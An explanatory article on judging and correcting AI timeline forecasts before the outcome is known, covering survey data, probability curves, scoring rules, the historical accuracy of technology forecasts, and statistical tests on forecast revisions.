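# Correcting overconfident AI timeline forecasts before the outcome is known

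## What it means for a forecast of a date to be wrong before the date arrives

A timeline forecast is an estimate of when a technology will reach a defined milestone, such as the first fusion power station that sells electricity. A careful forecaster attaches probabilities to a range of dates instead of naming one year. Governments, companies and research funders plan around such forecasts, and when a technology develops slowly, they have to act long before anyone can check the forecast. AI timelines are forecasts of when AI systems will match or exceed people at most or all work. Here too, people are making decisions about safety rules, schooling and investment now, though the event may be decades off.

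Much of the evidence on what AI researchers expect comes from surveys that AI Impacts, a research group, has run since 2016. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the 2023 round, which drew 2,778 respondents and included questions about two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when machines working without human help can do every task better than people can, and at lower cost. Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when the same is true of every occupation. Both definitions exclude work where being human is itself the advantage, such as serving on a jury, and both concern feasibility, not adoption. Respondents date the two milestones decades apart, even though they sound like nearly the same event.

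Current estimates run from this decade to the end of the century. In the latest survey round, from December 2024, the researchers' 50% dates were 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL, according to a Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation review that language models drafted and researchers checked, puts the median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) on the forecasting site Metaculus at about 2033. AGI here means roughly AI at human level across most economically valuable work. Some heads of AI companies expect it within one to four years, and some sceptics of present methods say the 2050s or later. Differing definitions explain part of the spread, but Sarma and colleagues find substantial disagreement even among people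 who share a definition and look at the same data.

### Reading dates off a curve

Let T be the unknown date on which the milestone arrives. A timeline forecast is then a cumulative distribution,

F(t) = P(T ≤ t),

the probability that the milestone has arrived by date t. The curve can only rise, and it may level off below 100% if the forecaster thinks the milestone might never come. The 50% date, or median, is the t at which F(t) = 0.5. The 10% and 90% dates work the same way, and the stretch between them is the forecaster's 80% range.

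To get points on the curve, an interviewer can name years and ask for probabilities, or name probabilities and ask for years. AI Impacts calls these the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities framings, and its surveys use both. Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. The 2023 result for HLMI was 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047; for FAOL it was 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging call for judgement, so the published curve depends partly on the analysts' choices.

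The same curve also contains a hazard rate, the probability per year that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet:

h(t) = [F(t) − F(t − 1)] / [1 − F(t − 1)].

*My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The chance that AGI has not arrived falls from 75% to 50% in the seven years between the first two dates, which implies a steady hazard of 5.6% a year. It falls from 50% to 25% over the next eleven years, which implies 6.1% a year. Although the forecast looks like a bet on the mid-2030s, it gives AGI a nearly constant chance, about one in seventeen, of arriving in any year from 2027 to 2045 if it has not arrived already.

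A forecast also changes as time passes without the event. If the event has not happened by date s, the probability that it happens by a later date t becomes [F(t) − F(s)] / [1 − F(s)], where F(t) is the original probability of arrival by t. If 2034 passes with no AGI and no other news, the essay's figures imply that the median moves eleven years later, to 2045, even if the original forecast contained no mistake.

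### Too early, or too steep

Suppose that in 2026 an engineer gives the first commercial fusion plant a 10% chance of opening by 2034, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2046, on a symmetric bell-shaped curve (the numbers are invented). This forecast is already wrong in 2026 if the evidence available then supports a different curve, which we can call the warranted curve. In more practical terms, it is wrong if the engineer's method, applied to many projects, produces ranges that contain the actual dates less often than the stated probabilities imply. A plant that opens in 2048 would not prove the forecast wrong, because even a faultless forecaster expects one date in ten to fall after the 90% mark.

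The table shows two ways for the warranted curve to differ from the forecast.

| Curve | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date | Chance by 2030 | Share of actual dates in 2034–2046 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer's forecast | 2034 | 2040 | 2046 | 1.6% | 80% (as stated) |
| Warranted curve, if the forecast is too early | 2044 | 2050 | 2056 | under 0.01% | 20% |
| Warranted curve, if the forecast is too steep | 2028 | 2040 | 2052 | 14% | 48% |

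In the middle row, the engineer's forecast has the right width but is too early. This is timing optimism, a systematic tendency to forecast dates earlier than the actual ones. "Optimism" here refers only to earliness, so the term also applies to someone who dreads the event. Adding ten years to every date corrects the engineer's forecast.

In the bottom row, the engineer's median is right, but the range is half as wide as it should be. This forecast is overconfident, and doubling each date's distance from the median corrects it. Adding ten years instead would make the median wrong and leave the range just as narrow. Widening the too-early forecast would still leave its median ten years too early.

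Timing optimism and overconfidence both push actual dates outside the stated range, so telling them apart requires knowing which side the misses fall on, not just how many there are. With timing optimism, about 80 dates in 100 come after 2046 and practically none before 2034. With overconfidence, about 26 in 100 fall on each side. The difference matters to anyone who has to prepare for an early arrival, because the engineer's 1.6% chance by 2030 is far too high if the error is timing optimism and nearly nine times too low if it is overconfidence.

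Forecasts can be both too early and too steep, or they can be too late or too flat. Shifting a forecast later and widening it are also harder to tell apart when the median is close. An event that hasn't happened yet can't arrive before today, so a forecaster whose median is three years away has almost no room to widen on the early side, and widening mostly pushes dates later.

### Scoring when the outcome is known

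Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often those events happen. For a calibrated forecaster, 70% of the events called 70% likely happen, and 80% of actual dates fall inside the 80% ranges. But calibration alone is easy to achieve. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that looked for the track record of forecasts ten or more years ahead, notes that anyone can look well calibrated by giving a fair coin a 50% chance of heads.

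The Brier score also rewards a forecaster for committing to one side when that side turns out right. For N yes-or-no questions it is

BS = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the stated probability and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. An 80% forecast costs 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. The score is also "proper", meaning that honesty is the best policy. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but states p, the expected penalty is

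q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is smallest at p = q.

One can score a forecast of a date by splitting its probability curve into yes-or-no questions. The engineer's forecast gives the fusion plant a 14% chance of opening by the end of 2035, 50% by 2040, 86% by 2045 and 98% by 2050. If the plant opens in 2048, the Brier score for these four probabilities is 0.25, no better than answering 50% every time. But all four outcomes depend on one opening date, so they are much weaker evidence about the engineer's habits than four separate projects would be.

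### Why AI timelines escape this scoring

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, a 2026 paper on testing AI forecasters, lists the qualities of a useful forecasting question, including resolution within a reasonable time and a base rate away from 0% and 100%. A question about HLMI lacks at least the first of these qualities, and it has other problems.

HLMI will arrive at most once, but even one outcome gives some information about a forecast. If the fusion plant still doesn't exist at the end of 2046, the probability of that result was 10% if the forecast was sound, 26% if it was overconfident and 80% if it was too early. The result would suggest that the forecast was too early but not establish it, and it would come twenty years after the forecast was made.

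Until the event happens, the forecast is censored, meaning that we know only that the arrival date is after today. Leaving censored forecasts out of an evaluation biases it. If a hundred separate projects each had the engineer's too-early forecast, about twenty would have finished by the end of 2046, practically all of them within their 80% range. An evaluator who scored only those twenty would miss the evidence against the forecasts, which is in the eighty unfinished projects, and conclude that the forecasts were excellent.

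The record of long-range forecasts in general is thin for the same reason. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) found that the overwhelming majority of technology forecasts in accuracy studies look only three to five years ahead, and called assessments of long-term accuracy "almost non-existent". The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked political experts questions with horizons of up to 25 years, but according to Open Philanthropy, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due when he published his results in 2005. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a panel rated open research questions in the field. Seven of the nine panellists rated the question of how effective long-range AI forecasting can be as highly important, but the panel scored it as the least feasible of all the questions.

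If a milestone is vague, we may not be able to tell whether a forecast was right even after its date has passed. Open Philanthropy quotes a 1964 forecast that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The forecast came true in quite different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands of users or billions. AGI already has this problem. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll by the outlet Cybernews in which 22.3% of 103 researchers answered that AGI exists. The poll was small and online, but respondents disagreed about whether AGI had arrived even though the poll gave them a definition. HLMI has a stricter definition, "every task", which should make premature claims easier to reject.

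A decision-maker also cannot simply pick the forecaster with the best record. Sarma and colleagues describe most older AI predictions as informal, with vague targets and no systematic tracking. AI researchers know the technology but have no particular record as forecasters, while superforecasters have top records in forecasting tournaments on short-range questions but no particular knowledge of the technology. Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for weighting one kind of expertise against the other, and no guarantee that calibration on short-range, well-specified questions carries over to long-range, vague ones.

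### Methods that do without the outcome

An outcome-free method tests or corrects a forecast without using the outcome of the forecasted event. The strict form uses only forecasts. An analyst might compare one person's successive estimates, the same person's answers to logically linked questions, or different people's forecasts. A looser form also uses the outcomes of other events. If comparable projects have typically taken longer than forecast by some factor, the analyst applies that factor to the current forecast.

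Strict methods don't assume that AI resembles anything else. But they only compare forecasts with other forecasts, so they can miss a mistake that all forecasters share and hold consistently. Borrowing uses real outcomes from older cases, but its answer is only reliable to the extent that those cases resemble AI.

*ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark of how well AI systems forecast, routinely scores forecasts on prediction-market questions that are still open. It uses the Brier formula, (p − o)², but replaces the outcome o with the previous day's crowd forecast c, so a forecast p scores (p − c)². The rationale is that crowd forecasts tend to approach the truth as the resolution date nears. But high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has no known resolution date nearby, and the crowd's own estimate is in doubt.

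Detecting an error is also not enough to correct it. A correction needs a direction and a size, such as how many years later or earlier to move the forecast, or a factor by which to widen it. Suppose a survey respondent gives HLMI a 30% chance by 2035 and a 20% chance by 2045. These answers are inconsistent because F(t) cannot fall, but we can't tell from them whether the first is too high or the second too low. In the 2023 survey, 196 participants gave answers that fell over time. Grace and colleagues had no way to repair those answers and deleted them. Borrowed errors have the opposite problem, because a rule such as "add half again to the remaining time" always gives a direction and a size, even for a forecast that had nothing wrong with it.

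## How well experts have forecast slow technologies

A rule such as "add half again to the remaining time" only makes sense if earlier forecasts fell short by about that much. Researchers can check this because many technologies for which experts forecast dates or prices have since arrived or missed their dates. When researchers have compared experts' stated ranges with outcomes, the ranges have usually been too narrow. The direction of the error is much less consistent. Cultured meat came years later than most forecasters predicted, while solar power became cheap long before the standard energy models projected.

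### Ranges that miss

Experts regularly estimate the future cost and performance of technologies for governments and companies. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, sum up the retrospective reviews of such estimates: many were not very accurate, and they were often seriously overconfident, with actual values too frequently outside the stated ranges. (Their own remedy includes briefing the experts on policy and economics, which led to wider ranges in a pilot study.)

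Energy costs provide a fairly clean test. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, looked at six energy technologies for which specialists had given probability ranges for future costs, and compared the ranges with actual costs in 2019. They then asked how well a simple formula would have done from the same starting years. One formula, Wright's law, makes cost depend on cumulative production X,

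C = a · X^(−b),

so that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The other, a generalised Moore's law, has cost fall by a fixed percentage every year. Both produce a range as well as a central figure.

The forecasts' ranges ran from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so they should have contained the actual 2019 cost 90% of the time. The formulas' ranges contained it much more often than the experts' ranges did. Wide ranges alone don't explain the formulas' advantage, because their medians were also more accurate for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from a research centre that took part. The experts knew far more about the technologies than a cost curve contains, but this knowledge seems to have made them more confident without making them more accurate.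 Still, six technologies over at most ten years is a small sample, and some of the experts' ranges contained the actual cost.

Psychologists have found the same pattern in range estimates generally. *Overconfident Pessimism*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites a research review in which people's 80% ranges typically contained the truth 30% to 40% of the time. If such ranges are centred correctly and errors follow a bell curve, they would have to be about 2.5 to 3.3 times as wide to contain the truth 80% of the time. Part of the problem seems to be how people produce a range. The essay also reports that the hit rate rose to nearly 60% when researchers asked for the low end and the high end in separate steps, so that people had to think of reasons for each.

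Individual experts differ widely from the average. According to Resources, a magazine on environmental economics, some experts' 90% ranges have less than a 10% chance of containing the true value, while others' contain it about 90% of the time. Widening everyone's range by the same factor would make the well-calibrated experts' ranges too wide.

Experts may also do better if they aren't asked to estimate costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 method in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs customising. Analysts then look up how fast costs have fallen for technologies with similar ratings. When the method's inventors tried it on onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, 83% to 100% of the projected cost range overlapped with actual costs. But they already knew those costs, so the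 test was easier than a real forecast.

### Dates that came too soon

Cultured meat is grown from animal cells, without raising and slaughtering animals. *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic* (2021), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that grew partly out of a project at the research group Rethink Priorities, collects 273 public predictions about it, most of them from cultured meat companies and a handful of scientists. Of the 84 that had come due when the post appeared, 9 were right. By January 2022, 90 predictions that cultured meat would be on the market had come due. Ten were right, and the other 80 all overestimated how much cultured meat would be on sale. The forecasters looked from a few days to 50 years ahead, but nobody who looked more than seven years ahead got a sale date right.

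The post's scoring was also generous. It treats cultured meat as having reached the market in December 2020, when a private club in Singapore began selling chicken nuggets made of about 70% cultured meat. Eat Just, which made the nuggets, sold them at a loss. One of the predictions scored as correct was Eat Just's own claim, that same month, that it would sell the nuggets within the week. Several others said only that a product was "at least" a certain number of years away.

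Even so, a list like this can hardly show when predictions were too late. A prediction that a product will be on sale "within five years" is wrong if the product takes six years, but correct if it takes one. One commenter on the post also argues that we should expect companies' predictions to be too early, because public optimism helps them attract money and staff. Anders Sandberg, a researcher on long-term technology, suspects that pessimists are missing from such lists because people who think a technology is impossible or remote don't bother to predict a date for it. The record is therefore a good reason to distrust company announcements, but weaker evidence of what a disinterested specialist would have predicted.

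In 2022, Rethink Priorities asked a panel of forecasters and experts about cultured meat, and they gave it a low chance of reaching significant production volumes. *Rethinking the future of cultured meat* re-examines that exercise after more promising news from the industry, though much of the news comes from sources that may have a stake in it. The panel may have overcorrected for earlier optimism, or the industry may be too optimistic again.

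People with less to sell have also forecast technologies too early. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, listed 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright (2002) reports that judges rated fewer than half as good forecasts that came true in time. If "very likely" means at least 80%, then 80 or more should have come true. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with less than half in every other field. Albright attributes this difference to the steady trends in cost and capability that computing already had in 1967, which a forecaster could extend.

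*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* is harsher on the magazine *MIT Technology Review*. Of 40 technologies the magazine picked as coming breakthroughs, four had exceeded $10 billion in sales ten to fifteen years later. But this test would count a useful technology with $9 billion in sales as a failure, and the paper says that too little time may have passed.

Some evidence suggests that people closer to a subject make more optimistic forecasts about it. *Past speculations of the future*, a review of health-technology forecasting, reports that in large German and Austrian surveys of technology experts in the 1990s, those who rated themselves most knowledgeable tended to be more optimistic than those who claimed somewhat less knowledge. This would matter for AI forecasts, since most respondents to AI surveys work in the field.

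### Forecasts that were too cautious

Solar power became cheaper faster than forecast. The large computer models that climate researchers use to plan energy policy assumed that solar costs would fall by 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020. According to a summary of *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, a 2022 paper, they fell by about 15% a year. Over ten years, the assumed rate would cut costs by 23%, and the actual rate by 80%.

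A cost forecast implies a date when the technology will become cheap enough for some purpose. The cost of solar power fell 15% a year, so it fell as far in less than two years as it would have in ten at the models' rate. Someone who used the models to predict when solar power would become cheap would have given a date that was far too late.

Wind energy costs also fell much faster between 2015 and 2020 than specialists surveyed in 2015 had predicted. *Expert Elicitation Survey Predicts 37% to 49% Declines in Wind Energy Costs*, by Beiter, Wiser and colleagues, repeated the survey in 2020, and the new cost forecasts for 2050 were 50% lower than the old ones. Meng and colleagues found that median forecasts from both experts and formulas were above the actual 2019 cost for five of the six technologies they studied. They suggest that widespread policies and market forces changed the whole energy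 sector at once. If so, the errors share a cause, and the six results are closer to one piece of evidence than to six. Forecasters have also been too optimistic about green technology. In a 2022 tournament, they overestimated progress in climate technologies, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

Scientists have also confidently predicted that something would not happen soon, or ever. Ernest Rutherford called power from atoms "moonshine" in 1933, and eighteen years later a reactor was producing electricity. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and they flew in 1903. *Overconfident Pessimism* uses these cases to argue that experts can mistake their ignorance of a solution for evidence that the solution is far away. Experts who know little about when a breakthrough will come should widen their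 range on both sides, which rules out a confident "not for fifty years".

That argument is logically sound, but the quotations can't show how common the mistake is. A reader of the essay asked how anyone could call people overconfident without counting the pessimistic predictions that came true. Another pointed out that five years before the first moon landing, it correctly looked a few years away. People remember Rutherford's remark because it was so wrong. They remember forecasts that proved too optimistic for the same reason, as in the old joke that fusion power is always thirty years away. Fusion forecasts may well have been too early, but we can't tell from a joke who predicted which date, or how many physicists expected fusion to take longer.

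### Long-range forecasts that held up

A fairer method is to assess every forecast in a given set of documents, good and bad. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, by Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti, does this for military technology. Kott writes in War on the Rocks that they were lucky with their material, because when the Soviet Union collapsed, a number of authors wrote about how warfare would change and described the weapons of 2020, from guns and missiles to unmanned vehicles and electronic warfare. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025) puts the accuracy of such forecasts at 76% or better, depending on what counts as accurate.

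That is a good result for forecasts made twenty or more years ahead, but it is weak evidence that the dates were accurate. If an author expected a certain drone in 2020 and armies already had it in 2005, the forecast can still look right even though it was fifteen years off. We would also need to know how many of these forecasts any well-informed reader could have made in 1995.

Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, measured errors in forecast dates. Open Philanthropy chose documents that looked ten or more years ahead, including *The Limits to Growth* and reports by NASA and the United Nations. Mullins's team extracted 769 forecasts from 16 of them, on subjects from technology to population, and used 423 in the statistical analysis. A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon before or after the forecast date. For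 example, a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. The team also recorded a signed error, the actual date minus the forecast date, and found that the forecasts as a whole were equally likely to be too early and too late.

An earlier study by the same organisation, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, 2013), reached a similar result for technology alone. Forecasts overestimated the time needed as often as they underestimated it. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen at all, and quantitative methods were better at predicting when. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, as they were in Kahn and Wiener's list.

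If these two results are right, there is no general optimism about timing to correct. But the 30% rule is lenient over long horizons, since a thirty-year forecast can miss by nine years and still count as a success. Both studies can also calculate a signed error only for events that have happened, which excludes some of the longest delays.

The best long-range evidence on probability forecasts comes from politics. Philip Tetlock's 25-year forecasts were still open in 2005 but have now reached their deadline. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, scores forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. The forecasters gave probabilities that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether borders would change through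 secession, war or negotiation. Over 25 years, 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions came out "yes".

On nuclear weapons, the specialists did better than the others, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. Over 10 and 25 years, they easily beat a forecast of no change everywhere. They also beat a forecast that gave every country the same probability, set to how often changes actually occurred. On borders, the specialists did about as well as the others, scoring 0.097 against 0.092.

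Both groups' probabilities were typically within about five percentage points of the actual frequencies. This is a real but small exception to the rule that experts are overconfident. Only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) changed their nuclear status. The answer scale moved in steps of ten points, so forecasters rounded small risks to zero, which made up 65% of all their answers. When events are this rare, a forecaster who answers zero to almost every question will look well calibrated.

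On average, the forecasters overestimated the chance of new nuclear powers by a given year and underestimated the chance of border changes, which amounts to expecting the first too soon and the second too late. The underestimate was statistically clear only over five years. The 1997 group answered both sets of questions, so a general habit of expecting events too early or too late does not explain their results.

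### Problems with the records

Open Philanthropy commissioned Mullins's study for its own review of long-range forecasting, but found the results hard to learn from. It says the same of the studies by Kott and Perconti, by Fye, and by Albright. Many old forecasts are too vague to score, like the 1964 one about a data facility with "wide access". Others are precise but hard to check. For example, a 1980 forecast was that 400 cities would have more than a million inhabitants by 2000, but the sources that Mullins's team found gave no figure for that year. The team could verify the outcomes of 435 of the 761 forecasts that looked assessable. Events that never happened may be harder to verify than events that did, in which case the verified forecasts make the forecasters look more accurate than they were.

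Most of the forecasts also lack probabilities, so we can't tell whether a forecaster who missed a date made an error or was just unlucky. One scientist said in January 2020 that cultured nuggets and burgers "might be available in the next two years". The cultured-meat list counts this as correct because the nuggets appeared, but the claim that they "might" would have been just as true if they hadn't.

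Leaving out censored forecasts can also hide most of the delay. In an invented example, five projects begin in 1980, each forecast to finish in 1990, and an evaluator checks on them at the end of 2000.

| Project | Actual finish | Error | What the evaluator knows at the end of 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1988 | 2 years early | 2 years early |
| B | 1992 | 2 years late | 2 years late |
| C | 1995 | 5 years late | 5 years late |
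| D | 2005 | 15 years late | at least 10 years late |
| E | 2020 | 30 years late | at least 10 years late |

The average delay is ten years. An evaluator who includes only the finished projects gets (−2 + 2 + 5)/3, or 1.7 years, and might conclude that the forecasts were nearly unbiased. Counting D and E as exactly ten years late raises the average to five years, which is closer but still too low. The median is a better measure here because the evaluator can already calculate it correctly in 2000. It is five years, since D and E will have longer delays than C whenever they finish.

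The signed errors in Mullins and Fye have this defect, so the true balance probably leans further towards forecasts that were too early. The difference may be small, because most of Mullins's documents date from before 1991 and many of their forecasts were for 2000 or earlier. An event forecast for 2000 could be fifteen years late and still have happened by 2018.

Counting every forecast whose date has passed, as the cultured-meat post does, avoids leaving out the late arrivals but introduces the opposite bias. Suppose that in 2010 six people forecast when a product will arrive, and they name 2012, 2015, 2018, 2022, 2025 and 2028. It arrives in 2020, the average of their dates. But anyone who checks at the end of 2019 finds three forecasts that have come due, all of them too early, because the three later forecasts aren't in the count yet. For cultured meat this bias can explain only part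 of the result, because few of the outstanding predictions had dates more than five years ahead. It is more serious for AI, where a tally of failed forecasts of human-level machines includes people who said 2020 but not those who said 2060.

### Widening without shifting

Correcting for these problems would probably somewhat strengthen the evidence of timing optimism, at least for products whose makers are seeking investment. The solar and wind forecasts would still be too pessimistic. Adding years to every technology forecast would have made the dates for cultured meat more accurate and those for cheap solar power less accurate.

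Misses that fall mostly on one side can still be evidence that ranges are too narrow, because the side changes between fields and a forecaster in a new field doesn't know which it will be. In the energy study the medians were mostly too high, which on its own suggests that the forecasts need shifting. But suppose that experts in half of all fields name dates that are on average six years too early, and experts in the other half name dates that are on average six years too late. The engineer from the previous section gave an 80% range of 2034 to 2046 for the first commercial fusion plant. In either kind of field, only about half of the actual dates would fall inside ranges like that. Someone who studied one field afterwards would find a bias, but if the engineer can't tell which kind of field fusion is, the right correction is to keep the median at 2040 and widen the range to about 2030 to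 2050.

How much to widen the range of a real forecast is much less certain. The measured failures are in cost forecasts up to ten years ahead and range estimates in psychology studies, and a technology's arrival several decades away could be harder to predict than either. Tetlock's nuclear specialists also show that some long-range probabilities need little correction. Moving the median requires evidence about the particular field or forecasters, such as a financial interest in early dates or earlier forecasts that kept slipping.

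## What changes in a forecast reveal

Suppose an expert said in 2020 that a technology would arrive in 2030, said in 2023 that it would arrive in 2034, and now says 2038. At most one of these dates is right, and an observer might guess that the next one will be even later. Several tests turn that guess into a calculation. They need only a series of forecasts of the same event made at different times, called a fixed-event forecast, and they work whether or not the event has happened. Economists developed them mostly for forecasts of growth and inflation, where there is a new event to forecast every year. A single distant event provides much less data, and the popular version of these tests, "it's been twenty years away for decades", is poor evidence of a mistake.

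### Revisions that keep going the same way

Let pₜ be the probability that a forecaster gives, at time t, to a milestone arriving by some fixed date, such as the end of 2040. A rational forecaster's probabilities have the martingale property:

E[pₜ₊₁ | what the forecaster knows at t] = pₜ.

A forecaster's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities she might hold next year. If she says 40% now but expects to say 50% on average next year, she already has a reason to say 50%. News will still change her forecast, but she can't expect it to go up or down on average.

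The same rule holds for the mean of a date forecast but not for the median, which is what AI surveys usually publish. A forecaster who gives a milestone some chance of never arriving also has no mean date. The probability of arrival by a fixed year is therefore the safest thing to track.

The economist William Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, built a test on this idea. If nothing the forecaster knew predicts her next revision, then her last revision doesn't predict it either. An analyst can check this by regressing each revision rₜ on the one before,

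rₜ = a + b · rₜ₋₁ + error,

where b should be zero. A positive b means that revisions tend to continue in the same direction, as when a forecaster takes in bad news a little at a time. A negative b means that she tends to take part of each revision back. Nordhaus tested forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. In 50 of his 51 tests, revisions were positively correlated.

A positive b is a reason to move the forecast further in the direction it last moved. If b is 0.5 and a date has just slipped by two years, we should expect it to slip by another year next time, half a year the time after, and so on, for a total of two more years. The corrected forecast adds those two years now. In general, it adds b/(1 − b) times the last revision. Unlike most methods that don't use outcomes, this one gives both the direction and the size of the correction, but estimating b takes many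 revisions.

The value of b also depends on whether the revisions come from one forecaster or from a panel's average. Lahiri and Zhao (2020), in *The Nordhaus Test with Many Zeros*, ran the regression on monthly forecasts of US growth, inflation and unemployment that 72 professional forecasters made between 1985 and 2020. For individuals, b was slightly negative, between −0.02 and −0.11, but for the panel's average forecast it was strongly positive, between 0.40 and 0.61. An average can be sluggish even if none of its members is. If half the panel responds to a piece of news in January and half in February, the average moves twice in the same direction, while each member moves only once. So a b estimated from survey averages may help correct the next average, but applying it to one person would correct for a delay that person doesn't have.

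Passing the test for correlated revisions is weak evidence that a forecaster is good. *An Investigation into the Uncertainty Revision Process of Professional Forecasters* (Clements, Rich and Tracy, 2024) quotes Nordhaus's remark that a baboon could pass by wiring himself to a random-number generator. An analyst also can't use the test to fault a forecaster who says 2040 every year whatever happens, because there are no revisions to correlate.

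### Changing one's mind without becoming surer

A forecaster can pass Nordhaus's test and still change her mind too much. Evidence ought to make her more certain on average, so if she swings widely and ends up as unsure as before, she may be reacting to noise. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, make this exact for yes-or-no questions. They define

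movement = Σ (pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)²,

uncertainty at time t = pₜ(1 − pₜ),

and show that a rational forecaster's expected movement equals the expected fall in her uncertainty.

Two tosses of a fair coin show how this works. Before the first toss, the chance of two heads is 25%, so uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to zero and movement is 1/16. If it is heads, the probability goes to 50% and then to either 0% or 100%, and movement is 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so movement averages 3/16, the same as the uncertainty that the tosses remove. The general proof takes one line. Over a single step, movement minus the fall in uncertainty simplifies to

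(2pₜ − 1)(pₜ − pₜ₊₁).

The forecaster knows the first factor at time t, and the second averages zero because of the martingale property, so the product averages zero too.

Now take a forecaster who goes from 50% to 70%, then to 40%, then to 60%. Her movement is 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.17. Her uncertainty has fallen from 0.25 to 0.24, a reduction of 0.01. Movement and reduction are equal only on average, over all the paths that the news might have produced, so seventeen times as much movement as reduction on one path is not damning in itself. Someone who starts at 50% should expect 0.25 of movement by the time the question resolves, and this forecaster has moved less than that so far.

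Rational forecasters who start at 50% have an average movement of at most 0.25, so no more than one in twenty can have movement above 5. A path that starts at 50% and has movement above 5 is therefore evidence of irrationality at the usual 95% level. Augenblick and Rabin lower this cutoff to 2.07 with a more complicated proof, and their simulations suggest that the true cutoff is nearer 1.31. Even so, a forecaster who switched between 40% and 60% once a year would need 33 years to reach 1.31. A single path can't show that a forecaster moved too little, because a rational person who receives little news will also hardly move.

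The test is stronger with many questions. An analyst can average the difference between movement and reduction over all of them and see whether it is distinguishable from zero. Augenblick and Rabin advise against this unless the total movement in the data is at least 3. They applied it to three datasets:

- More than three thousand people forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. They showed 20% more movement than reduction in uncertainty, and those who moved a lot on one question tended to do so on others.
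- An algorithm that updates the chance of the home team winning a baseball game showed slightly too little movement.
- Prices on Betfair, a large betting market, showed about the right amount once the researchers had removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

The geopolitical result agrees with the slightly negative b that Lahiri and Zhao found for individual economists. Both suggest that individuals overreact a little to news, even where a group's average forecast changes too slowly.

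Excess movement supports pulling probabilities towards 50%. In the one-step formula, 2pₜ − 1 is positive above 50% and negative below it, so a positive average means that probabilities tend to drift back towards the middle and were too extreme. Pulling a timeline forecast's probabilities towards 50% widens the forecast. The fusion engineer from earlier sections gave a 1.6% chance of a commercial plant by 2030 and 98% by 2050. Moving each figure a tenth of the way to 50% gives 6.4% and 93.2%, which makes both an early and a late arrival more likely. Too little movement would support pushing probabilities away from 50%. To estimate how far to move them, an analyst would regress each revision on how far the previous probability was from 50%. The 20% excess in the geopolitical data is not a measure of that distance.

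### Dates need a stated spread

The test doesn't work on a series of dates alone. Augenblick and Rabin show that almost any sequence of mean estimates could come from a rational forecaster if we don't know how uncertain the forecaster was. A probability that moves between 1% and 99% many times is suspicious, but an estimate of a sum of money that moves between $0.01 and $0.99 is unremarkable if the final sum could be anything from a loss of $1,000 to a gain of $1,000. So we can't call the expert's move from 2030 to 2034 to 2038 irrational without knowing the range that came with each date.

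If the forecaster states a spread as well as a mean, the law of total variance applies. Today's variance must equal the variance she expects to have left later plus the expected square of the change in her mean:

σ₀² = E[σ₁² + (μ₁ − μ₀)²].

Suppose her standard deviation is 3 years in both her first forecast and her next, but her mean moves by 4 years in between. The right-hand side on this path is 9 + 16 = 25, which suggests that her first standard deviation should have been nearer 5 years than 3. If she hasn't changed her methods, her current standard deviation should probably be widened by the same factor, 5/3.

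One path is weak evidence here too. If her original 3 years was right, the quantity in brackets averages 9, but since it can't be negative, it can still reach 25 as much as 36% of the time. The same pattern in a dozen forecasts of unrelated projects would be much stronger evidence.

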